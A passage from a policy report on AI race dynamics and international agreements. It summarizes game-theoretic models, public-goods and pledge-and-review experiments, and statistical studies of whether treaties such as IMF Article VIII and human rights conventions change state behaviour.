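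Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1, hostility is at its maximum, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, which creates a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If hostility falls by half, two teams choose complete safety. If hostility stays at its maximum but the two teams each learn their own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

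This last result is a problem for anyone who relies on transparency. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines it in a more realistic model, where the weaker state can win by luck. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety to get ahead if they find they are close. On balance, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

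Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own delayed satellite into orbit within four months. Secrecy, however, sped up the race for long-range missiles. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are too few to establish which is more common.

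What the parties to an AI agreement disclose therefore matters. A report that only confirms a training run stayed below a limit is less likely to provoke a race than one that also reveals how close a rival is. It may be difficult to confirm the first without revealing the second, a problem that also arose in arms control.

Close rivals are also harder to hold to an agreement. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a less capable laggard will not use a risky technology unless it first catches up with the leader. Having few parties helps compliance, but much of that advantage disappears if they are nearly equal.

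Private development of AI probably makes unenforced promises less reliable. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies, so each country acts as one player. In practice, a company might break a limit without its government's knowledge, or the government might knowingly ignore the breach. Companies also have commercial reasons to oppose restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against some copyright rules on the grounds that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Governments can reduce the problem by writing limits into domestic law.

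Companies can also make promises to one another. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population of developers that copy successful strategies. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that wins by working unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. When the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though the group would do best if everyone worked safely.

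Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers in their model pledge to work safely. A developer may refuse without penalty, but if it pledges and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. This makes safe work more common in the dangerous range and leaves developers free to take risks when the danger is low. The result depends on effective punishment. When the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat, some developers still pledge and then cheat.

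The pledge in this model is voluntary in that developers choose whether to join, but it is still enforced. The study therefore supports sanctions that developers choose to accept, not promises without sanctions. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a developer's public reputation could serve as punishment, but in their simulation the punishment is a loss of speed. A disaster in the model also ruins only the developer that took the risk, whereas the greatest fear about advanced AI is an accident that harms everyone.

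### When an accident would hurt everyone

Racing may be irrational if an accident would also harm the state that cheats. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue this about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a race also raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and the remaining problem is whether they can trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race, but they concede that racing might still make sense against an opponent certain to race.

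In the single-round version of their model, Abraham and colleagues identify the point at which shared danger changes the game. Let A be the payoff for developing AGI first, B the payoff for coming second, and c the cost to both countries if either accelerates. Let x be a careful country's chance of being first against an accelerating rival. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

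(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 2. If c is above 2, neither country gains by abandoning mutual care, and an agreement could hold without sanctions. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too. Each country therefore needs good reason to believe the other is complying.

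In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to pause. They assume that an AI developed in a race has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause is stable if the catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if the catastrophe were about nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Between those thresholds, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

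Both thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is less certain who would win. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also extends a race model to risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

The main weakness of this argument is that the parties may disagree about the danger, in which case the less worried one determines the outcome. Suppose that, in the example from Abraham and colleagues, a loss of control would do 50 units of harm to each country. One government puts its probability at 20%, so its expected harm is 10, and it would keep an agreement. The other puts the probability at 2%, so its expected harm is 1, which is below the threshold of 2. The second government accelerates, and the first, expecting this, accelerates too, even though it considers the race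 disastrous.

Abraham and colleagues exclude this disagreement by giving both countries the same beliefs, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work. Experts are also divided. Roussel and colleagues cite survey results from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave a disaster of this severity at least a 10% chance. They argue that concern is growing, pointing to polls, public statements, new safety institutes and the US executive order of 2023. That order was later revoked, which suggests that official concern can also fall.

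A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to deploy first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers a developer that gives itself, say, a 60% chance of avoiding disaster and its rival only 50%. If a disaster would do 100 units of damage, deploying first seems to reduce the expected damage by 10. With a deployment cost of 10, the developer would go first even if the AI were worth almost nothing to it. The worse the possible disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. Both developers can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

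Tan also argues that a shared danger may not deter even parties that agree about it. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of deploying safely, deployment costs 10, and the winner gets everything. A disaster harms both sides equally, whoever causes it, so its size doesn't affect whether a side would rather deploy first or let the other do so. Each side would rather deploy first if the AI is worth more than 20. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, each side deploys at an expected loss because it expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. If the loss from a disaster rises to 1,000, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 1,020.

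This result depends on assuming that someone will deploy. Tan compares going first with coming second in a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues also allow both sides to hold back. An agreement is meant to restore the option of holding back. Shared danger can therefore support an agreement while each party believes the others will wait, but it offers little protection once they stop believing this.

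Fear of an accident makes cheating less attractive, but it can also weaken the threat of retaliation that holds a reciprocal agreement together. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with an 80% chance that an immediate race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then lasts only until about month 10.

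Sharing the benefits of AI could reduce the temptation without punishing anyone. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, which sometimes produces a pact both sides want to keep. Tan proposes that the winner share the AI's value with the loser. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the loser would need about 45% of that value to remove the incentive to deploy at an expected loss. But the winner would have to hand over that share after winning, when the loser might have no way to collect it.

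## What experiments show about promises, publicity and punishment

Experiments show how people actually behave, while formal models show what rational parties would do given assumed payoffs. Researchers randomly assign participants to situations that differ in one feature, such as whether players can punish one another, so that feature probably explains any clear difference in behavior. Random assignment also removes the selection effect, because participants do not choose the rules they play under.

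### Cooperation with and without punishment

The standard laboratory test is the public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma with several players. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. A free rider who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

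The 112 participants, students in Zurich, played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds with a second stage, in which they saw what each group member had contributed and could buy punishment points to assign to one another. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. Two points cost 2 tokens, and ten cost 30. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others changed members every round.

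| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | No punishment: all rounds | No punishment: last round | Punishment: all rounds | Punishment: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Contributions typically decline without punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a review of 12 similar experiments in which players at first contributed 40% to 60% of their tokens on average, but 73% of players gave nothing in the final round. In their own experiment, contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended.

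Their explanation is that many people will contribute if others do, but hate being exploited. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by contributing less. This also hurts the members who cooperated, as reciprocity does in any agreement with many parties. Punishment can target the free rider instead. In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. That would cut a free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, well below the 32 each player earns under full cooperation. When players in these groups were punished after holding something back, they contributed more in the next round 89% of the time.

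Players punished free riders even in groups that were about to break up. If they had cared only about money, nobody would have punished anyone, because punishing cost tokens and the experiment had a known end. This partly answers the common doubt about whether anyone will pay to impose sanctions.

Punishment lowered earnings at first. Stable groups earned more with punishment than without it only from the fourth round, and groups whose membership changed did so only in the last two rounds. By the final round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in stable groups and 10% in changing ones.

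Some of the improvement in the experiment may have come from transparency rather than punishment, because players saw individual contributions only when they could punish, and otherwise saw just the group total. Punishment was also easier than it is between states. Players didn't know who had punished them, and a punisher could spend 2 tokens to reduce a free rider's 44 tokens by almost 9. Governments usually impose sanctions openly, and a powerful target can retaliate.

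### Why pledges rose more than contributions

Participants in that experiment made no promises. *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) added promises and criticism to a game modeled on the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and review one another's progress.

In the experiment, 195 German students played in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive chips worth €1, and could contribute any of them to the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of this "catastrophe" by two percentage points. An expensive chip contributed above 50 therefore cost its owner €1 but was worth €0.45 to each player, or €2.25 to the group. Of that €0.45, €0.40 came from the lower risk of catastrophe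 and €0.05 from a separate benefit.

Each group first chose a target for its total contribution, and each player then pledged an amount. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The players then contributed in two stages, and everyone saw every choice after each stage. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), and the group saw each player's average grade. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings. Depending on the version, grading came after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

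In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Groups that graded one another set higher targets and pledged more, but their contributions rose much less reliably. Grading after the pledges or between the contribution stages did not significantly change contributions. Groups that expected grades at the end contributed 19% more than groups without grading, which reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. With only ten groups in each of these versions, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.112), but a moderate benefit is also possible.

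The gap between pledges and contributions arose because a pledge cost nothing. When players graded each other before contributing, each extra chip pledged improved a player's grade by about a third of a point. When they graded at the end, they could compare pledges with contributions, and a higher pledge earned a worse grade for the same contribution. Players recognized empty promises, but a bad grade cost the offender no money.

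Players' contributions were more closely related to what they expected from others than to what they had pledged themselves. Pledging one more chip was associated with contributing 0.31 more, while expecting the other players to give one more chip each was associated with contributing 0.77 more. These are only correlations, since Barrett and Dannenberg did not assign pledges or expectations at random, but they suggest that pledges help mainly when others believe them.

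Free riders could destroy that belief. Barrett and Dannenberg defined them as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 each. When the other players saw a free rider, they reduced their own second contributions. Transparency can therefore spread non-cooperation as well as discourage it, which is a particular concern for an AI agreement with only a few important members.

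Even the groups without grading could see everyone's pledges and contributions, so the experiment measures only what criticism adds to transparency. At least one laboratory test of a different pledge-and-review procedure found that it clearly improved cooperation, so the exact rules may matter.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that countries should keep pledge and review but combine it with other measures. One candidate is a threat to withhold trade. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports a later experiment on agreements that tied cooperation on trade to cooperation on a public good. The link helped in some cases and hurt in others, depending on how much players could gain from trade relative to the public good. Adding a sanction to an agreement can therefore leave its members worse off.

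### Criticism and public opinion

International criticism may have more force if voters care about it. *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (Tingley and Tomz, 2022) tested this in surveys of American adults. In the first, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut carbon emissions by 25%. Each participant was randomly assigned to read that the government then passed no new laws, cut emissions by 5% or cut them by the full 25%. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

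| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had partly complied. Most people already disapproved of inaction, and criticism changed few minds about a government that had kept its promise. Without criticism, moving from partial to full compliance would raise approval of the government by 9 percentage points. If foreign countries criticized it only for falling short, the gain would be about 30 points.

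This is encouraging for AI agreements, because partial compliance may be common. A developer might run some of the safety tests it promised and skip the difficult ones. But Tingley and Tomz told participants exactly how far the government had fallen short, and criticism would probably be less persuasive if experts disagreed about whether the tests were adequate.

Governments can also answer their critics. In a follow-up experiment, the government agreed with the criticism, apologized and promised to do more. This reduced the loss of approval for partial compliance from 22 points to 8, while telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16. Apologizing is much easier than complying, but the experiment could not show how long voters would accept apologies without action.

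The effect of criticism depended more on respondents' party than on who the critics were. Criticism of partial compliance lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, but whether the critics were American allies made no clear difference.

These experiments cannot show whether criticism works only against a government that has broken a promise, because the United States had joined the agreement in every scenario. When it cut emissions by the full 25%, its critics said it had done too little but did not accuse it of breaking a promise, and their criticism had almost no effect. But the cut was also five times as large as in the partial-compliance scenario, so the missing accusation may not be why the criticism had so little effect.

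There is better evidence that making a commitment itself changes public opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports related survey experiments in which public support for emissions controls was much higher when the United States had joined the Paris Agreement, even though its targets were voluntary. A promise without a penalty can therefore strengthen a policy's domestic supporters.

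Criticism may be less useful for persuading a country to join in the first place. *Catching flies with vinegar or honey?* describes a survey experiment about a hypothetical treaty banning explosive weapons. Praise from other countries increased support for joining, but shaming did not.

Criticism can also backfire. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (2026) distinguishes between its effects on people's views of the policy, of their government in general and of activists who oppose the policy. Each effect can also run in the opposite direction and strengthen support for the government. Participants in a survey experiment read whatever the researchers show them, but in ordinary life many people never see foreign criticism, or see it only through sources that reject it.

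### Where climate experts expect shaming to work

For *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement*, Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed people involved in climate diplomacy about naming and shaming. The results are expert opinion rather than experimental evidence. According to UC San Diego's summary of the study, *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% of the more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who took part supported using the Paris Agreement's transparency rules to compare countries' efforts, and 57% expected naming and shaming to substantially affect their own country's climate policy.

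The experts who expected the most from shaming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, high public concern about climate change and ambitious commitments. Shaming may therefore help willing countries keep their commitments without persuading reluctant ones to do more. The study found that it would probably work least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, including China. If the same is true of AI, public criticism would put less pressure on China than on the United States, the other leading AI power.

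The experts mostly wanted scientists and neutral international organizations to do the shaming. But according to UC San Diego, earlier studies found such bodies ineffective at it, partly because their job is to keep countries cooperating. Campaign groups and the media are more effective. An AI agreement might therefore need to make enough information public for outsiders to make the accusations.

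### Experiments on AI itself

Few experiments deal directly with AI agreements. The closest laboratory study is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people recruited online played companies racing in pairs to develop a technology. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won a prize, but if it had developed unsafely, it could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

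Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that people would work more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants often chose unsafe development even when a winner who always chose it had a 90% chance of losing everything.

The researchers looked for other patterns only after seeing the data, so these patterns need a new experiment to confirm them. Participants were more likely to work unsafely after their rival had done so. If the two were level and the participant had just worked safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80% to 90% higher after an unsafe move by the rival. The evidence that falling behind encouraged unsafe work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one of two versions of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and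 not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

Each participant could see the rival's previous move, progress and accumulated risk, yet unsafe work remained common, so transparency alone did not prevent a race. But the participants had made no agreement, so the result is weak evidence about whether transparency can help rivals keep one. A setback also harmed only the company that had taken the risk, whereas a disaster that harmed everyone might give rivals a reason to cooperate.

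Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI regulations with randomly varied features. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Choosing government over company control, or international over national regulation, had only about a quarter as large an effect. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. An international AI agreement may therefore have the least public support in China and the United States, the countries whose participation matters most.

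Some American surveys are more favorable. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that respondents preferred multinational and public-private oversight of AI, although they also considered American dominance very important. In a University of Maryland survey, 74% of Americans favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. The question combined the ban with its enforcement, so the result does not show whether people would prefer the same ban without an enforcement agency. Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary inspections or penalties either.

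### From participants to governments and companies

Experiments can show that one feature of an agreement changes behavior under controlled conditions, which is hard to learn from real treaties. Applying such a result to governments or AI companies requires assuming that nothing left out of the experiment would reverse it. Participants in these games risked a few dozen dollars at most and made their own decisions. A government has to consult officials, allies and legislators, and a company answers to investors who may not share its chief executive's anger at a free rider.

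Players in these games also learned almost immediately what others had done, and no free rider could gain enough from one round to escape punishment in the next. Both conditions may fail in an AI race, so the success of punishment among students is weak evidence that sanctions would deter a state that expects to gain a decisive lead.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding transparency, commitments, monitoring and liability to their race game. An experiment in which some pairs could inspect each other, some could impose penalties and some could do both could separate the effects of inspection and penalties, which Fehr and Gächter's design combined. It still could not reproduce the choice facing a government that believes losing the race would threaten its survival.

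## What statistical studies of treaties find

To find out whether treaties work, researchers compare countries that joined with countries that did not, or the same countries before and after joining. These studies cover real governments with real stakes, which no experiment can offer. But researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to countries, as they can assign students to a game with or without punishment. Countries choose whether to join, so the selection effect is a problem again.

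### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), is the broadest attempt to combine this research. Hoffman describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

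The original studies measured very different outcomes, from trade flows to torture, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. If a treaty reduces some abuse by 2 points and the standard error is 1, Z is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 and Z would rise to about 4, even though the treaty's effect was the same. An average of Z-statistics therefore indicates how strongly the evidence points in one direction, but not how much good the treaties did.

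In the table, the results by policy area come from Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and the number of treaties with enforcement mechanisms comes from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Average effect | Treaties with enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Significant, in the intended direction | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | Not significant | 2 of 5 |
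| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | Not significant in any of the four areas | 0 of 28 |

Some individual results are odd. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labor, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade agreement, had one of the largest effects in reducing it. Trade may have reduced child labor by making families richer. But it is hard to see how a children's rights treaty would increase child labor, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic rewards.

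A statistically insignificant average also does not show that the treaties had no effect. With only five environmental treaties, a few failures could lower the average enough to hide a success. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance either have not worked or lack rigorous studies, a weaker claim than the one in the original paper's title.

### Two treaties with enforcement

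Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features that negotiators can choose: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This is limited support for the enforcement school, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. Anything else unusual about those two treaties could be mistaken for an effect of enforcement, no matter how many studies of them are combined. The result also provides no direct evidence about enforcement in security or human rights treaties, because none of those in the sample had enforcement mechanisms.

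The count depends on what qualifies as enforcement. In the Nautilus interview, Poirier defines it as a specific sanction or consequence delivered by a court, committee or other legal authority. Hoffman's team counted no human rights treaty as having enforcement, even though it studied the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court can order governments to compensate victims. Koremenos, by contrast, counted many human rights agreements as having punishment provisions. Hoffman's team had originally planned a broader category of enforcement that included "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties, according to its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. With so few treaties, moving one or two between categories could change the result.

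According to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, and 11 of the 20 had none. This is some of the best evidence in the study that formal penalties are not always necessary, though countries may have kept these agreements because of reciprocity rather than goodwill.

The study's finding that transparency made no difference is also weaker evidence against the managerial school than it seems, because transparency can mean no more than self-reporting. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 commentary on the new pandemic agreement, notes that countries can manipulate the self-assessments they file under existing health rules. It still argues that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with "soft" international law. Poirier and Hoffman conclude instead that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth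 the effort without enforcement, but two treaties are not enough to support that advice.

Treaty effects were largest in studies that measured them from signature, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, when a state formally accepts the treaty, and absent in those that measured from its entry into force. The team infers that successful treaties work mainly through socialization, meaning that negotiation, publicity and contact between officials change what governments regard as normal. If so, the legal process that follows signature matters less than many lawyers assume.

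This is possible, but governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies. A study that measures change from the date of signature would then credit the treaty with reforms that were already under way. The studies also covered different treaties and outcomes, so the pattern does not come from following the same treaty from one stage to the next.

### Did the promise change anything?

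The best-known dispute about selection concerns Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept it promise, among other things, to let people obtain and use foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as paying for imports. Article VIII is a useful test of the effect of reputation because the IMF neither directly rewards countries for accepting it nor punishes them for staying out. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure markets, and that breaking it hurts their reputation with those markets.

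The data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, initially suggest that the commitment works very well. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. After adjusting for economic growth, currency reserves, use of IMF loans and other factors, Simmons still found that the commitment made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

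Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. If mostly sick people took it, a later difference in health between those who did and those who didn't would reveal little about the drug. Something similar may have happened with Article VIII, because the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the roughly four years before signing, which means much of the change that seemed to result from signing had already happened.

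Adjusting for growth or reserves does not solve this problem if the cause went unrecorded, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets. Von Stein therefore built a model with one equation for whether a country signs and one each for restrictions among signatories and non-signatories, and allowed the unexplained parts of these decisions to be correlated. Among signatories, the correlation was −0.53, meaning that countries with an unexplained inclination to sign also tended, for unexplained reasons, to avoid restrictions. After allowing for this, she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

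Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them. If breaking a promise harms a government, then a government that expects to break it has good reason not to make it. One would therefore expect only willing countries to sign if the promise also binds them later, when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Simmons and Hopkins added that some countries may have lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, in which case the treaty led to those reforms too.

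Von Stein had anticipated this last point. Countries were much less likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed than in later years. A government building a reputation would be unlikely to spoil it soon after signing. Countries that eventually signed also behaved differently from the rest long before signing, which suggests they were a different kind of country from the start.

The rest of the reply concerned the statistics. Simmons and Hopkins found that the new model changed several things besides how it handled selection, and they separated some of these changes. The figures below are for a country whose last restriction was one year earlier.

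| Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons's approach, repeated in 2005 | 26 percentage points |
| The same, with a probit instead of a logit model | 22 points |
| Von Stein's model, assuming no hidden selection | 16 points |
| Von Stein's full model | 13 points |

Switching between logit and probit, two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, changed the estimate by about as much as correcting for hidden selection did, although researchers often treat that choice as unimportant. The largest difference came from how the models handled the time since a country's last restriction. The final estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 29 points.

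Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical flaw in the new model. One of its variables equaled one only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing almost perfectly and made the estimates unreliable. They preferred matching, which compares each signatory with non-signatories that had similar recorded characteristics, and found an effect close to Simmons's original one. Among the signatories they could match, the share with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing, so this group showed little of the early reform.

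But matching does not answer the strongest part of von Stein's criticism, because two countries can have the same growth and reserves while only one has a government determined to open its economy. The exchange makes it likely that the promise had some effect in the first years after a country lifted its restrictions, when the temptation to bring them back was probably greatest. However, the promise is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 26% and 76%.

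### Human rights as the hardest test

Human rights treaties are a harder test of unenforced law because reciprocity cannot support them. A government that tortures its citizens usually does other governments no direct harm, and they would gain nothing by torturing their own citizens in return.

The early results were discouraging. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared records on torture, fair trials and other rights in 166 countries. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than otherwise similar countries that had not. Hathaway suggested that ratifying can relieve pressure on a government by letting it express a commitment that nobody will check. But she acknowledged that her analysis could not separate a treaty's effects from the reasons countries joined it.

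Selection may explain much of the link between joining human rights treaties and committing abuses. Washington Monthly reports that the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated states' underlying preferences by adapting a method for placing members of Congress on a political scale by their votes. He concluded that the link probably reflects which states join.

Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, offer an explanation for why abusive governments join at all. A dictator who signs the convention and then openly violates it faces greater legal danger after losing power, so doing this shows opponents a determination to stay in office at any cost. If this is right, some governments sign because they intend to break the promise, the opposite of the selection effect in the IMF case. Selection can therefore make a treaty look either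 better or worse than it is.

The measurements may also mislead. Most of these studies score countries from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Fariss argued that both organizations have become stricter, because they look harder for abuse and count more acts as abuse. If a report from 1980 counts only killings in custody and one from 2000 also counts beatings, a country could reduce both and still receive a worse score. Because the number of ratifications grows over time, most observations of treaty members come from the later, stricter years, which makes ratification look harmful. After Fariss adjusted for the changing standard, ratifying the torture convention was associated with better treatment of citizens instead of worse.

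Correcting the scores does not show whether ratification caused human rights to improve. Chilton and Posner pointed out that nearly every country has ratified most of these treaties and that human rights have improved over the same decades, so the two would be correlated even if ratification had no effect. When Chilton and Posner accounted for these trends, the apparent benefits of ratification disappeared.

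Averages across all countries may also hide benefits in some of them. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons argued that human rights treaties work mainly through people inside a country. Ratification can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and give campaigners a promise to hold their government to. She found the clearest gains in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. Citizens of stable democracies already had most of the rights in the treaties, and citizens of stable dictatorships could not safely demand them. A reply to Posner on openDemocracy reports that human rights defenders regularly say the law empowers them. This fits Simmons's account, although people who work with a law may overestimate its influence.

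A treaty's effect also depends on the type of right. A research team's report on the grants database Grantome found that ratifying the main UN treaty on civil and political rights did not reduce violations of personal integrity, such as torture, even in countries with independent courts. Ratification did reduce violations of freedom of speech, association and religion, by an amount that depended on the courts and on how many bodies could block legislation. The results probably differ because courts need evidence. A newspaper can show a judge the order that closed it, but torture usually happens in secret and the police control most of the proof.

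Coercion may succeed where these domestic pressures fail. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton compared human rights treaties with trade agreements that mention human rights, across 177 states from 1972 to 2002. Trade agreements that made benefits conditional on respect for human rights often reduced repression. Human rights treaties and trade agreements that mentioned rights without such conditions did not consistently reduce it.

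This evidence is more useful than Hoffman and colleagues' because it compares agreements on the same subject with and without penalties. But governments also choose their trade agreements. A government already planning to reduce repression gives up little by accepting strict conditions, so it may be more willing to sign. The result supports enforcement, but the same objection applies to it as to the evidence for unenforced treaties.

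### Rankings as pressure on governments

Rankings can put pressure on governments that have made no commitment. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and when it placed them on a "watch list" of countries at risk of a lower tier.

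Part of this pressure was coercive, since countries in the lowest tier can lose some American aid. But the watch list itself carries no such penalty, so its effect could come from embarrassment, fear of falling to the lowest tier, or both. Passing a law is also easier than catching traffickers, and a government that wants a better grade may do only what the graders can easily see.

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index had even less formal power. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments changed their business regulations in response to it, partly because they thought investors were watching. The Indian government organized a campaign across several ministries to improve its ranking. The index is a borderline case for this report because its influence depended partly on markets.

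Governments also have a reason to influence a ranking that matters. The World Bank ended the index in 2021 after finding irregularities in its data, including in China's score. AI companies could likewise try to influence the groups that now grade them on safety, especially if those groups depend on the companies for information.

### Which findings apply to AI

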